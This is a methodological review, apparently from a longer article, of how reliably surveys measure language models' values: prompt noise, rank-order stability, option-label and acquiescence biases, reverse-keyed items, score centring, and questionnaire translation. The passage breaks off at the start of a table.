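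Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if the two sources are independent, because their variances add instead. In the example above, the combined noise would be $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.95$, and the pair would pass. Applying this rule to the rounded values in the paper's appendix leaves about 37 pairs, or 32 per cent, above 1. OpenAI's models also ran at their default temperature throughout, so their answers to different wordings already contain sampling noise, which the ratio counts twice. For Claude, however, the setup allowed no variation between seeds, so its ratios are too low. The figure of 42 per cent is probably too high, but noise is still a serious problem for about a third of the pairs.

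Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. Mistral answered the questions on God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 wordings, so part of this shift may come from missing answers. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units and never exceeded a ratio of 1. Although it is one of the steadiest models in the study, it landed so far up the secular dimension that it falls outside the published map, and its position does not resemble that of any country shown there.

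Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two models at all, because a position requires an answer to all ten questions. Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT-7B, a derivative further trained on Arabic text, gave none about national pride. They attribute this to safety training. If they are right, the most revealing questions are also the most likely to go unanswered. This explanation fits Llama better than AceGPT, which also failed to answer the harmless question about happiness under 24 of the 30 wordings and may have had trouble with the required format. Refusal was also unstable, since AceGPT answered the question about national pride in five runs out of ten with random sampling.

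The other ten models, including the four from Chinese developers that were placed on the map, all fell in its self-expression half. Their scores on the traditional–secular dimension ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, covering both halves, so they share a "Western" lean on only one dimension. This lean doesn't seem to result from asking in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in eleven languages and found that, whatever the language, their answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

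The models' distance from the centre is less informative than their direction, because a country's position averages thousands of people who disagree, whereas GPT-4o rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time. Any person with firm opinions would also land further from the centre than a country does.

### What to compare the noise with

The ratio's denominator is misleadingly named. It measures how much the chosen models differ, so the threshold depends on the panel, as Didenko and colleagues point out. Adding one model whose answers are far from the rest makes all the others look more reliable. On the question about homosexuality, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of the 29 alternative wordings, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. Its ratio is only 0.57 because the twelve models' averages on this question have a spread of 2.16. In a panel of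 similar models with a spread of 0.6, the same answers would give a ratio of about 2.

When comparing a parent with its derivative, what matters is whether the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty in each of their averages, not how widely ten other models are spread. That uncertainty is smaller than the ratio suggests, because the ratio describes a single answer. If answers to ten wordings vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.9, their average has a standard error of $0.9/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.28. But averaging cannot remove a shift that all the wordings share. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, the combative tone pushed the models 0.51 units towards secular values on average, and a study that used only combative prompts could not detect this shift, however many prompts it used.

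Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the variation between countries. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, and found that the averages of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models the same questions with the answer scale reversed, or with the full text of the answer required instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114. A researcher who compared two models tested in different formats could mistake an effect of the format for a difference between countries.

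The models' answers were also unstable when their values were tested indirectly. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the five models which applicant they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preferences significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. The second result is less convincing evidence of instability, since an employer and an applicant may well want different things from a letter.

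Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a hierarchy of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This undermines the claim that the model holds the hierarchy as a settled view, although it does not show that the forced choices were random. The model may have a slight but consistent leaning that appears only when it cannot answer neutrally, or training may have taught it that it should answer neutrally. Because the results depend on the format, studies should state whether they offered a neutral option.

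Khan and colleagues also found that when models were told to answer as people from a given country, their answers were still far from those of every human population. On average, the models were 6.14 times as far from a country as two countries were from each other, or 1.94 times as far with automatically optimised prompts. Part of this gap comes from comparing one respondent's answers with national averages. A single Brazilian's answers would probably be far from those averages too.

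### How many answers are enough

To address this problem, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) treats each run of a questionnaire as one respondent. Four small open models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey. They either gave a score immediately or reasoned first, and either picked the most probable token each time or sampled. The study measured a model's distance from a population as the squared difference between the model's answer and the human average, averaged over the questions. By this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in the study, are 0.069 apart.

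When Mistral reasoned first and sampled its answers, its distance from the United States was 0.022, about as close as some Western countries are to each other. When it was given the same prompts but always chose the most probable token, the distance was 0.188, well over twice the gap between Germany and Iran. Averaging explains some of this difference. Suppose a model answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the human average is 0.5. Each answer has a squared distance of 0.25, but the average of many answers has a distance close to zero. A study that samples more answers will therefore tend to find models closer to people, even if the models are the same.

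Libovický found that this distance stabilized after about 100 samples, while a measure that compares whole distributions of answers needed several hundred. Most earlier studies used between one and ten samples. Their rankings of countries by similarity to a model may still be right, but small differences between countries in those rankings are not very reliable.

A model's average answers can also be stable while the correlations between its answers are unrealistic. People who want a larger role for religion, for example, are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared such correlations across human respondents with those across a model's runs. Two countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95 on the resulting measure, whereas the models differed from people by 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setting that best matched the American averages was one of the worse ones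 on this measure, at 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated. Each run took place in a single conversation, which may have strengthened the correlations, since the model's earlier answers were part of its input.

### Rank order instead of scores

Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval, a set of two-option choices, to check whether models stay in the same order relative to each other even when their scores shift. Its 224 scenarios combine seven topics, four roles and eight aspects of value. Half of the aspects are on a scale from obedience to emancipation and half are on a scale from sacred to secular. Depending on the role, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English test at the temperature their developers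 recommend.

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. Suppose $m$ conditions each rank $n$ models, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks. Without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 if every condition ranks the models in the same order. If one condition ranks three models 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, the models' rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, the mean sum is 4, and W is 12 × 6/(4 × 24) = 0.75. Random rankings give an average W of $1/m$ for $m$ conditions, which is 0.5 for two conditions but only 0.14 for seven. Values of W from different numbers of conditions are therefore not directly comparable. The average rank correlation between pairs of conditions is easier to compare because random rankings give an average of zero for any number of conditions.

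| What changed | Conditions | Models | W, emancipative | W, secular | W by chance | Average rank correlation (emancipative / secular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.41 |
| English or Russian | 2 | 11 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.99 |

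All eight values of W are higher than chance would produce, but even weak agreement can achieve that. The order of the models hardly changes with temperature and changes little with language, but it changes more with role, where the correlation is a weak 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, while gpt-oss-120b ranged from fourth to eighteenth on the secular scale depending on the role. The benchmark can therefore identify models at the extremes but not order those in the middle, where a derivative and its parent may well rank close together.

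The order of the models changes less from topic to topic than the figures suggest. Each topic has only 16 scenarios per scale, and different topics use different scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not keep the same order. By reshuffling scenarios between topics, Didenko and colleagues estimated that the secular correlation could reach only about 0.44, close to the observed 0.41. For role, the ceiling was 0.56, well above the observed 0.35, so the role a model plays does seem to change the order.

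The stability of rank order also depends on which models are in the panel, because a small disturbance reorders models with similar scores more easily than models with very different scores. When Didenko and colleagues kept only the eleven models tested in both languages, whose scores lie closer together, agreement between roles on the emancipative scale fell from 82 to 63 per cent of its ceiling. Two of the twenty models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, also gave identical answers throughout, so the panel effectively contains nineteen models.

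GYROval uses a single prompt template, so it doesn't test the disturbance that mattered most to Nguyen and Ahmad, changes of template. Didenko and colleagues cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who compared model rankings across prompt templates on 25 benchmark tasks and found W below 0.55 on ten of them. GYROval also shows its two options in a fixed order, with the emancipative or secular one usually second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high under every condition, and its stable rank would not be evidence of its values.

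### What published tests report about themselves

Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural orientation and found reliability statistics in three. One statistic is the noise-to-signal ratio. Another comes from the role-playing study by Kovač and colleagues, in which the rank order of characters correlated at only 0.15 to 0.50 between contexts. The third comes from David Rozado's study, in which 24 models took eleven political tests ten times each. The typical standard deviation across retakes was 8 per cent of the mean, though this percentage depends on where each test places its zero.

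The count of three depends on a narrow definition. The same review says that another team reported a Kendall's W for emotions and personality traits, though not for values, and that the items in Value Portrait have an internal consistency of 0.76 to 0.96. Internal consistency shows that items meant to measure the same value rank the models alike within a single run of the test, but not that the scores would stay stable under a new prompt.

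Several of the remaining instruments could not have detected unstable answers. One team asked four models 45 questions from the World Values Survey and recorded a single answer to each. In CDEval, the benchmark from which GYROval took its format, GPT-4 answered each of the 2,953 questions once, on the assumption that its answers were stable.

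## Separating a model's views from its answering habits

A stable score may reflect only an answering habit. A model that answers "like me" to every portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire will seem to value both wealth and equality, even though its answers don't depend on what the portraits describe. This tendency to choose certain answers because of their format or position, regardless of the question's content, is called response bias, and averaging more answers does not remove it.

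### The pull of the letter A

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Option-label bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or number, and position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. When option A always comes first, a researcher cannot tell option-label bias from position bias.

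Suppose a model gives the answer "most people can be trusted" a probability of 0.8 when it is option A and 0.4 when it is option B. The average, 0.6, estimates how far the model favours the answer itself. Half the difference, 0.2, is how much being option A raises the probability above that average.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this pull in 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and presented the answers in many orders. They defined A-bias as the average probability of choosing A minus $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer,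 and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. It persisted when they moved the letter A to other places in the list, so at least part of the preference is for the letter itself.

The favoured letter varies between models. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent on a balanced set of four-option questions, while GPT-3.5 favoured C, choosing it 32.3 per cent of the time. Removing the letters reduced the imbalance considerably, but moving them to other positions barely changed it.

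When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to evenly spread on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. Even GPT-4, whose answers were the most similar to the population's, was closer to the population than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

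A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread of answers to questions about them is unsurprising. But the researchers found a related problem with opinion questions, including those from Pew and the World Values Survey. Models appeared most aligned with whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. On the survey they used, these groups' answers are the closest to random. A base model's apparent value prior may therefore be an even spread plus a tendency to choose option A. The newest models in the study are GPT-4 and Llama 3, so later base models may do better. A base model might also show a leaning when continuing text that it does not show when choosing lettered answers.

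### A test with reverse-keyed items

Shuffling the options does not remove acquiescence, because the model can still select "agree" wherever it appears. To detect it, researchers need reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of what the test measures. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while an acquiescent person agrees with both.

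Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a model of how respondent $i$ answers item $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's trait, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Over many items the noise averages out, so the respondent's mean answers to the forward items, $F$, and to the reverse items, $R$, are

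$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign. Across respondents, the constant $2m$ has no effect on the covariance and the cross-terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

A negative covariance means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in response bias.

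The same two means also give estimates of a single respondent's trait, $m + (F - R)/2$, and bias, $(F + R)/2 - m$. A model with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 has an estimated trait of 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and an estimated bias of 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher using only the forward items would have scored the model 4.2 and called it highly neurotic, while one using only the reverse items, recoded so that high numbers mean more neuroticism, would have scored it 2.2. These estimates assume that the bias shifts every item equally and that the forward and reverse statements are equally strong.

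### What separates 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied the test to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, and treated each as one respondent. They gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire, which counts as five instruments, and 24 risk-taking instruments, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. They had answers from 20,993 people for the personality items and 1,507 for the risk instruments. They presented each personality item in a new conversation, at a temperature of zero.

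Across the five personality traits, the correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Excluding five models that gave the same number for all 300 items left the model correlations between +0.55 and +0.74. If trait and bias are independent, a correlation $\rho$ implies that bias accounts for a share $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the systematic variation between respondents. That share was 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. These shares are calculated from the correlations, so they are not separate evidence.

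They also describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's answers. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, the trait would hardly vary and even a small bias would account for most of the variation. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated biases were often large and most models' estimated traits lay near the midpoint. Either way, a researcher comparing models on these instruments would mostly be measuring differences in answering habits.

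The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five traits. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large as the median person's on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, size made little difference. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so no single correction would work for all of them.

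Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. A recoded reverse item has an expected value of $\theta - b$, so two items with the same keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two with opposite keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. When every item is forward-keyed, bias raises the covariance between every pair of items. In a balanced questionnaire, these effects roughly cancel.

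Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, and this relationship was much stronger in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced instruments it was negative, as low as −0.52 on one task. Value Portrait's high internal consistency therefore does not by itself rule out a general habit of giving high or low ratings.

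Meyer and colleagues measured only personality and risk-taking, and they tested no base models, so applying their result to political and moral questionnaires is an inference. The mechanism should carry over because it depends on the answer format. The percentages may differ, since bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones, and developers train models more deliberately on political topics than on personality.

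### How the value questionnaires are keyed

The inference is most worrying for questionnaires without reverse-keyed items. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes all 21 portraits in the European Social Survey's version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each describes somebody who holds the value it measures, so none is reverse-keyed. One describes a humble and modest person, which conflicts with wanting admiration, but it counts only towards tradition and does not lower the achievement score. Researchers invert the answers before scoring because the survey codes "very much like me" as 1, but they invert every item, so this does not balance the keying.

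Other versions use the same form. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) reproduces items from a revised version, and they all begin "It is important to him" or "to her". *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, from the University of Texas at Austin, contains two similar short scales, and its instructions specify no reverse scoring. A researcher therefore has $F = \theta + b$ for each of the ten values, but no $R$ to separate $\theta$ from $b$.

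The answer scale adds a further problem. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the scale has more points on the positive side because people use that side more. Four of the six options rate the person as at least "a little like me". A model that tends to choose options in the middle of the list will therefore seem to endorse every value mildly.

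Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has no reverse-keyed items. Respondents answer each item from 0 to 5, and each foundation's score is the sum of six answers. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. A model that answers 3 to everything scores 18 on all five, which is below the moderate average on care and fairness and above it on loyalty, authority and purity. This is the typical conservative pattern, although the model has expressed no moral view. Two unscored items can help detect such answering. One is about whether it matters morally that someone was good at maths, and a model that answers 3 there is probably not responding to the content. Studies of models should report the answers to both items.

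The 2023 revision seems to have the same weakness. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) prints items from the revision and scores each foundation as a plain average. A model that agrees with everything will endorse both equal incomes and higher incomes for people who work harder.

A model's bias may also differ between the relevance and agreement halves of the original questionnaire. The format affects people's answers too. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Morality* that a statistical model of 464,229 people's answers fitted much better when it allowed for the two kinds of item.

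### What centring removes and leaves

Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire have a partial remedy. They centre the scores, which means subtracting each respondent's average over all items from that respondent's score on each value. With only forward-keyed items, the score on value $v$ is $\theta_v + b$ and the overall average is $\bar\theta + b$, so the centred score is

$$(\theta_v + b) - (\bar\theta + b) = \theta_v - \bar\theta$$

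Centring removes the bias, but it also removes the respondent's general level of endorsement, $\bar\theta$. Suppose a parent model rates the two power portraits 2 and all the others 4, while its derivative rates them 3 and 5 respectively. The raw scores differ by one point on every value, but the centred scores are identical. This is the right result if the derivative has only become more inclined to answer "like me", but it hides a change in values if the derivative now attaches more importance to all ten.

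Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, warn that in people the average rating can carry real information, since someone who rates everything highly may be more guided by values in general. They also give the example of a meta-analysis of 60 studies, in which the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality was −0.25 with raw scores and −0.57 with centred ones. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups, and raw scores for studying how the items relate to each other.

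Centred scores are relative to a model's average rating. If local fine-tuning raises a model's ratings of the two tradition portraits by one point and changes nothing else, its centred tradition score rises by about 0.9 and its scores on the other nine values each fall by about 0.1. A researcher should not describe those falls as weaker support for benevolence or security.

Centring also fails to remove bias that differs between items. If a model avoids the ends of the scale, the differences between its value scores will still be compressed. A model that gives socially approved answers will still rate equality high and wealth low. Balanced keying does not correct for socially approved answers either, because a respondent who wants to look good agrees with the flattering items and rejects the unflattering ones, producing the same pattern of scores as a real trait.

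### Yes and no

Evidence is mixed on whether models tend to agree with statements regardless of content, so researchers can't reliably predict the direction of the error. An early test, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2023), found a slight effect towards agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a larger one in the opposite direction in the 13-billion-parameter version.

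Braun (2025) objected in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that this test had used ambiguous questions of the form "wouldn't you say", and ran a larger one. It covered five models and nine tasks based on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In one task, the models judged whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun posed this as a choice between the two words, as a yes/no question, and as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, replacing the choice with a yes/no question raised the number of answers against the first option by 31 to 203 per cent. Braun concluded that models tend to answer "no" in English whatever it means, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. For comparison, the usual estimate of acquiescence in people is about 10 per cent.

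Braun's counts do not support the conclusion about English. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions, so half of all answers to the pair should be "yes". The counts give these shares:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
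| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often in English, and all five did in Polish, but the German results were mixed. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often a model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with how often it had chosen "void", but "no" to that question means that the clause is valid. The excess of "yes" answers still may not be acquiescence, because the prompts listed "yes" first, and a model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would also answer "yes" too often.

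Newer models instead lean towards "no" on moral questions. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short stories in six languages and asked about each in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" All 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no". On average, models supported a judgement 22 percentage points less often when the question named that judgement than when it named the opposite. The gap averaged about 10 points for two GPT-6 models and 38 for Qwen3.8-27B, and it depended heavily on the pairing of model and language. A model could therefore say "yes" more often in Korean than in English without judging anybody differently.

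Reversing a question by adding "not" makes a yes-or-no answer harder to interpret. A "yes" to "Do you not agree with what X did?" may indicate agreement or disagreement. Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule to interpret the opening word of each reply, then compared it with the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 31 per cent of replies to negative questions and 3 per cent of replies to plain ones. People also vary in how they answer negative questions, both between and within languages. Researchers should therefore write reverse-keyed items with an opposite term, such as "right" for "wrong", rather than with negation.

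### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy for label and position bias is to rotate the options. Showing every order of four options takes 24 prompts, but moving each option through each position takes only four. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which six GPT-4 calls gave slightly better results when they used different orders than when they repeated one order (62.5 against 60.9 per cent agreement). Telling a model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias. Rotation suits unordered options, but it would scramble the steps of a scale from "very good" to "very bad", so it makes more sense to reverse the whole scale and average the results from the two versions.

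Even then, a model may favor the option that repeats a word from the question. Huang and colleagues found this habit in every combination of model and language when they asked plain questions with lettered answers. Asking each question in two opposite wordings cancels this habit, along with any general preference for "yes" or "no". With this balancing, the models' yes/no answers ranked the stories much as their free sentences did, with a median correlation of 0.92. But most of that agreement came from judgments that all the models shared, such as condemning obvious cruelty. When the researchers removed this consensus, the correlation fell to 0.50. The differences between models, which matter most for comparing a derivative with its parent, were thus much less consistent across formats.

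A model can have strong answering habits even when opposite wordings of a question show little gap. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on moral dilemmas and separated the pull of the word "yes" from a pull towards affirming whatever the question proposes. In an ordinary yes/no question, saying "yes" always affirms the proposal, so the two pulls can cancel if they run in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no gap between "approve" and "oppose" questions (−0.08, where 1 is the largest possible pull), but when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a strong pull towards affirming (0.42). Averaging the answers to opposite wordings should still cancel both pulls, which corrects the score even when the gap does not reveal them. The pulls were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so contested political questions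 may be the most affected.

Huang also had the models answer in their own words and used other models to classify the decision in each reply. The models chose one side in 97.5 per cent of replies, and two classifiers from different developers never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The median correlation between the resulting positions and ratings on numerical scales was 0.87. This method avoids answer codes, but it suits chat models better than base models.

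Balanced keying is harder to add to an existing questionnaire. A balanced version of Schwartz's questionnaire would need portraits of people who care little for wealth, tradition or safety, and nobody could compare the new scores with existing national data until people had answered those portraits too. As an easier alternative, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items without changing the wording. Reversing the scale for all of the items did not help, and nobody has yet tested reversing it for half.

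## Translating the questionnaire and changing the language

A translated questionnaire is a different text, so the questions can change between languages as well as the answering habits. Survey organisations have developed safeguards against this problem over decades, but many studies of models use few of them.

### How survey organisations translate

The European Social Survey writes its questions in British English. According to its *Translation* page, each national team must then translate them into every language that at least 5 per cent of the population uses as a first language. The teams follow a procedure called TRAPD, after its five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation.

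Under the *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022), at least two translators work from English into their mother tongue, and each should be living in the target country at the time. Preferably, each translates the whole questionnaire independently. They then meet with a reviewer who understands questionnaire design to compare the versions item by item. An adjudicator decides anything they cannot settle. The team pretests the translation on members of the target population and may revise it further. Throughout, team members record the problems they met and the choices they made, so a researcher who later finds an odd national result can check how they worded the question.

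Many projects still rely on back-translation. One translator puts the questionnaire into the target language, another puts it back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) advise against this in *Translation*, a chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines. They argue that it is better to examine the translation itself, because comparing two English texts gives limited and sometimes misleading information about it.

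They give an example from the survey's fourth round, which included the statement "Employees often pretend they are sick in order to stay at home." In one country's language, the literal word for "employees" covers only administrative workers, whereas the English word covers everyone who works for an employer. A literal translation would have left out factory workers, so the national team wrote "employees and workers". Back-translation would probably have made the literal version look better, because a second translator would turn it back into "employees", exactly matching the English, while the correct version would come back as "employees and workers".

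A team has to adapt an item in this way whenever the closest translation would be narrower or broader in meaning than the original. Sometimes no equivalent wording exists, because the target language lacks a matching term or even a matching concept. Mohler and colleagues advise translators to get as close as they can and to record that the versions are not fully equivalent. Adaptation also has drawbacks. For example, "employees and workers" is longer, and a respondent may think differently of the two groups.

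Pretesting can catch errors that experts miss. In one translation, the survey's question about "herbal remedies" used a technical term meaning "phytotherapy". An independent assessor judged it correct, but most people probably didn't understand it. A language model would have no trouble with the word, so a model and a person given the same translation can in effect answer different questions.

Translation errors also spread. In 1985 the German version of the International Social Survey Programme contained a mistranslated question about taking part in demonstrations. Austria reused the German text, and researchers could not compare either country's answers with those from elsewhere.

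Something similar can happen in research on models. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) reports that Helwe and colleagues used machine-translated versions of the Political Compass in 33 languages, and that Nadeem and colleagues later reused the benchmark for other models. Mohler and colleagues, writing in 2016, accept machine translation only if people carefully review and adjudicate the result. Translation software has improved greatly since then, but the problem with "employees" would remain, because a system that receives one sentence at a time cannot determine which people the question is meant to cover unless somebody specifies them.

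### What a change in score can mean

Suppose model $m$ answers version $v$ of a questionnaire in language $l$. Leaving out random noise, its score is

$$Y_{mlv} = \theta_m + \lambda_{ml} + \tau_{mlv}$$

where $\theta_m$ is its score on the original English text, $\lambda_{ml}$ is the change in how the model behaves in language $l$, and $\tau_{mlv}$ is the effect of that version's wording. With only one Spanish version, a researcher can estimate the sum $\lambda + \tau$ but neither part of it. A shift of 2 points to the right might mean that the model behaves differently in Spanish or that the Spanish statements are easier for it to agree with. It might also mean that a 3-point change in behaviour and a translation effect of −1 have partly cancelled out.

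There is little reason to expect a translation to shift every model's answers by the same amount. If it softens a statement about abortion, a model near the borderline may switch from "disagree" to "agree", while one that answers firmly may not change. Such uneven shifts can change the models' ranking and make comparisons between them in that language unsound.

Besides values, $\lambda$ reflects how well the model understands the language and any answering habits specific to that language.

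### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested how much of a language shift remains when the translation changes. They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in the official English, Spanish and French versions. They sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They ran the questionnaire four times per model and language at a temperature of 0.5 and got 3,711 usable answers out of a planned 3,720. They scored the answers with weights from an earlier study by Motoki and colleagues, which assign 18 statements to the economic axis and 43 to the social one. Both axes run from −10 to 10, and low scores mean left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one.

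All five models were economically left-wing in every language, and 14 of the 15 placements were libertarian. Some models' scores still changed considerably with the language. GPT-3.5's economic score rose from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, while GPT-5.2's fell from −5.71 to −7.43. Qwen-2.5's scores hardly changed. Because some models shifted in opposite directions, a translation effect common to all models cannot explain the results.

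The shifts were large enough to reorder the five models. Four or five of the ten possible pairs switched order between English and Spanish or French, depending on the language and axis. Two random rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English order barely predicted the order in the other languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues caution that some models are practically tied. In English, for example, the three OpenAI models lie within 0.07 units of each other on the economic axis.

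Other reversals are large. Mistral Large was the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish, which accounts for all four economic reversals in Spanish. The general pattern does not depend on GPT-3.5, the oldest model and the one that moved furthest, since three to five of the remaining six pairs still change places without it. However, the eleven models that Didenko and colleagues tested on GYROval kept nearly the same order in English and Russian.

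To check whether the shifts depended on a few statements, Levy Yeyati and colleagues also recomputed each shift 10,000 times with random resamples of the statements. They counted 13 of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three language pairs) as robust because the resampling interval excluded zero at the 90 per cent level or stricter. The shifts that passed at 95 per cent were also more than twice as large as their standard deviation across the four runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them.

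Before looking at any answers, the researchers audited the official Spanish version for changes of meaning and flagged ten statements, or 16 per cent of the questionnaire. These ten produced 17 per cent of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22 per cent on the social axis, only a little more than their share of the questionnaire. Removing them did not change the direction of any robust Spanish–English shift.

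### New translations, new wording and a second test

The team then used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions directly from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19. Six other shifts became robust.

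Mistakes peculiar to the official translations are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but other translation effects are still possible. If Spanish has no good equivalent for an English phrase, both Spanish versions will have the same problem. The researchers also subtracted the same English answers from both sets of scores, so any oddity in the English wording affects both sets of shifts and makes them look more alike.

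In a further exercise, they reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by having DeepL translate each version into German and back. The economic shifts from English under the three procedures were as follows, with positive numbers meaning further right than in English:

| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, retranslated | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, retranslated | French, reworded |
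|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
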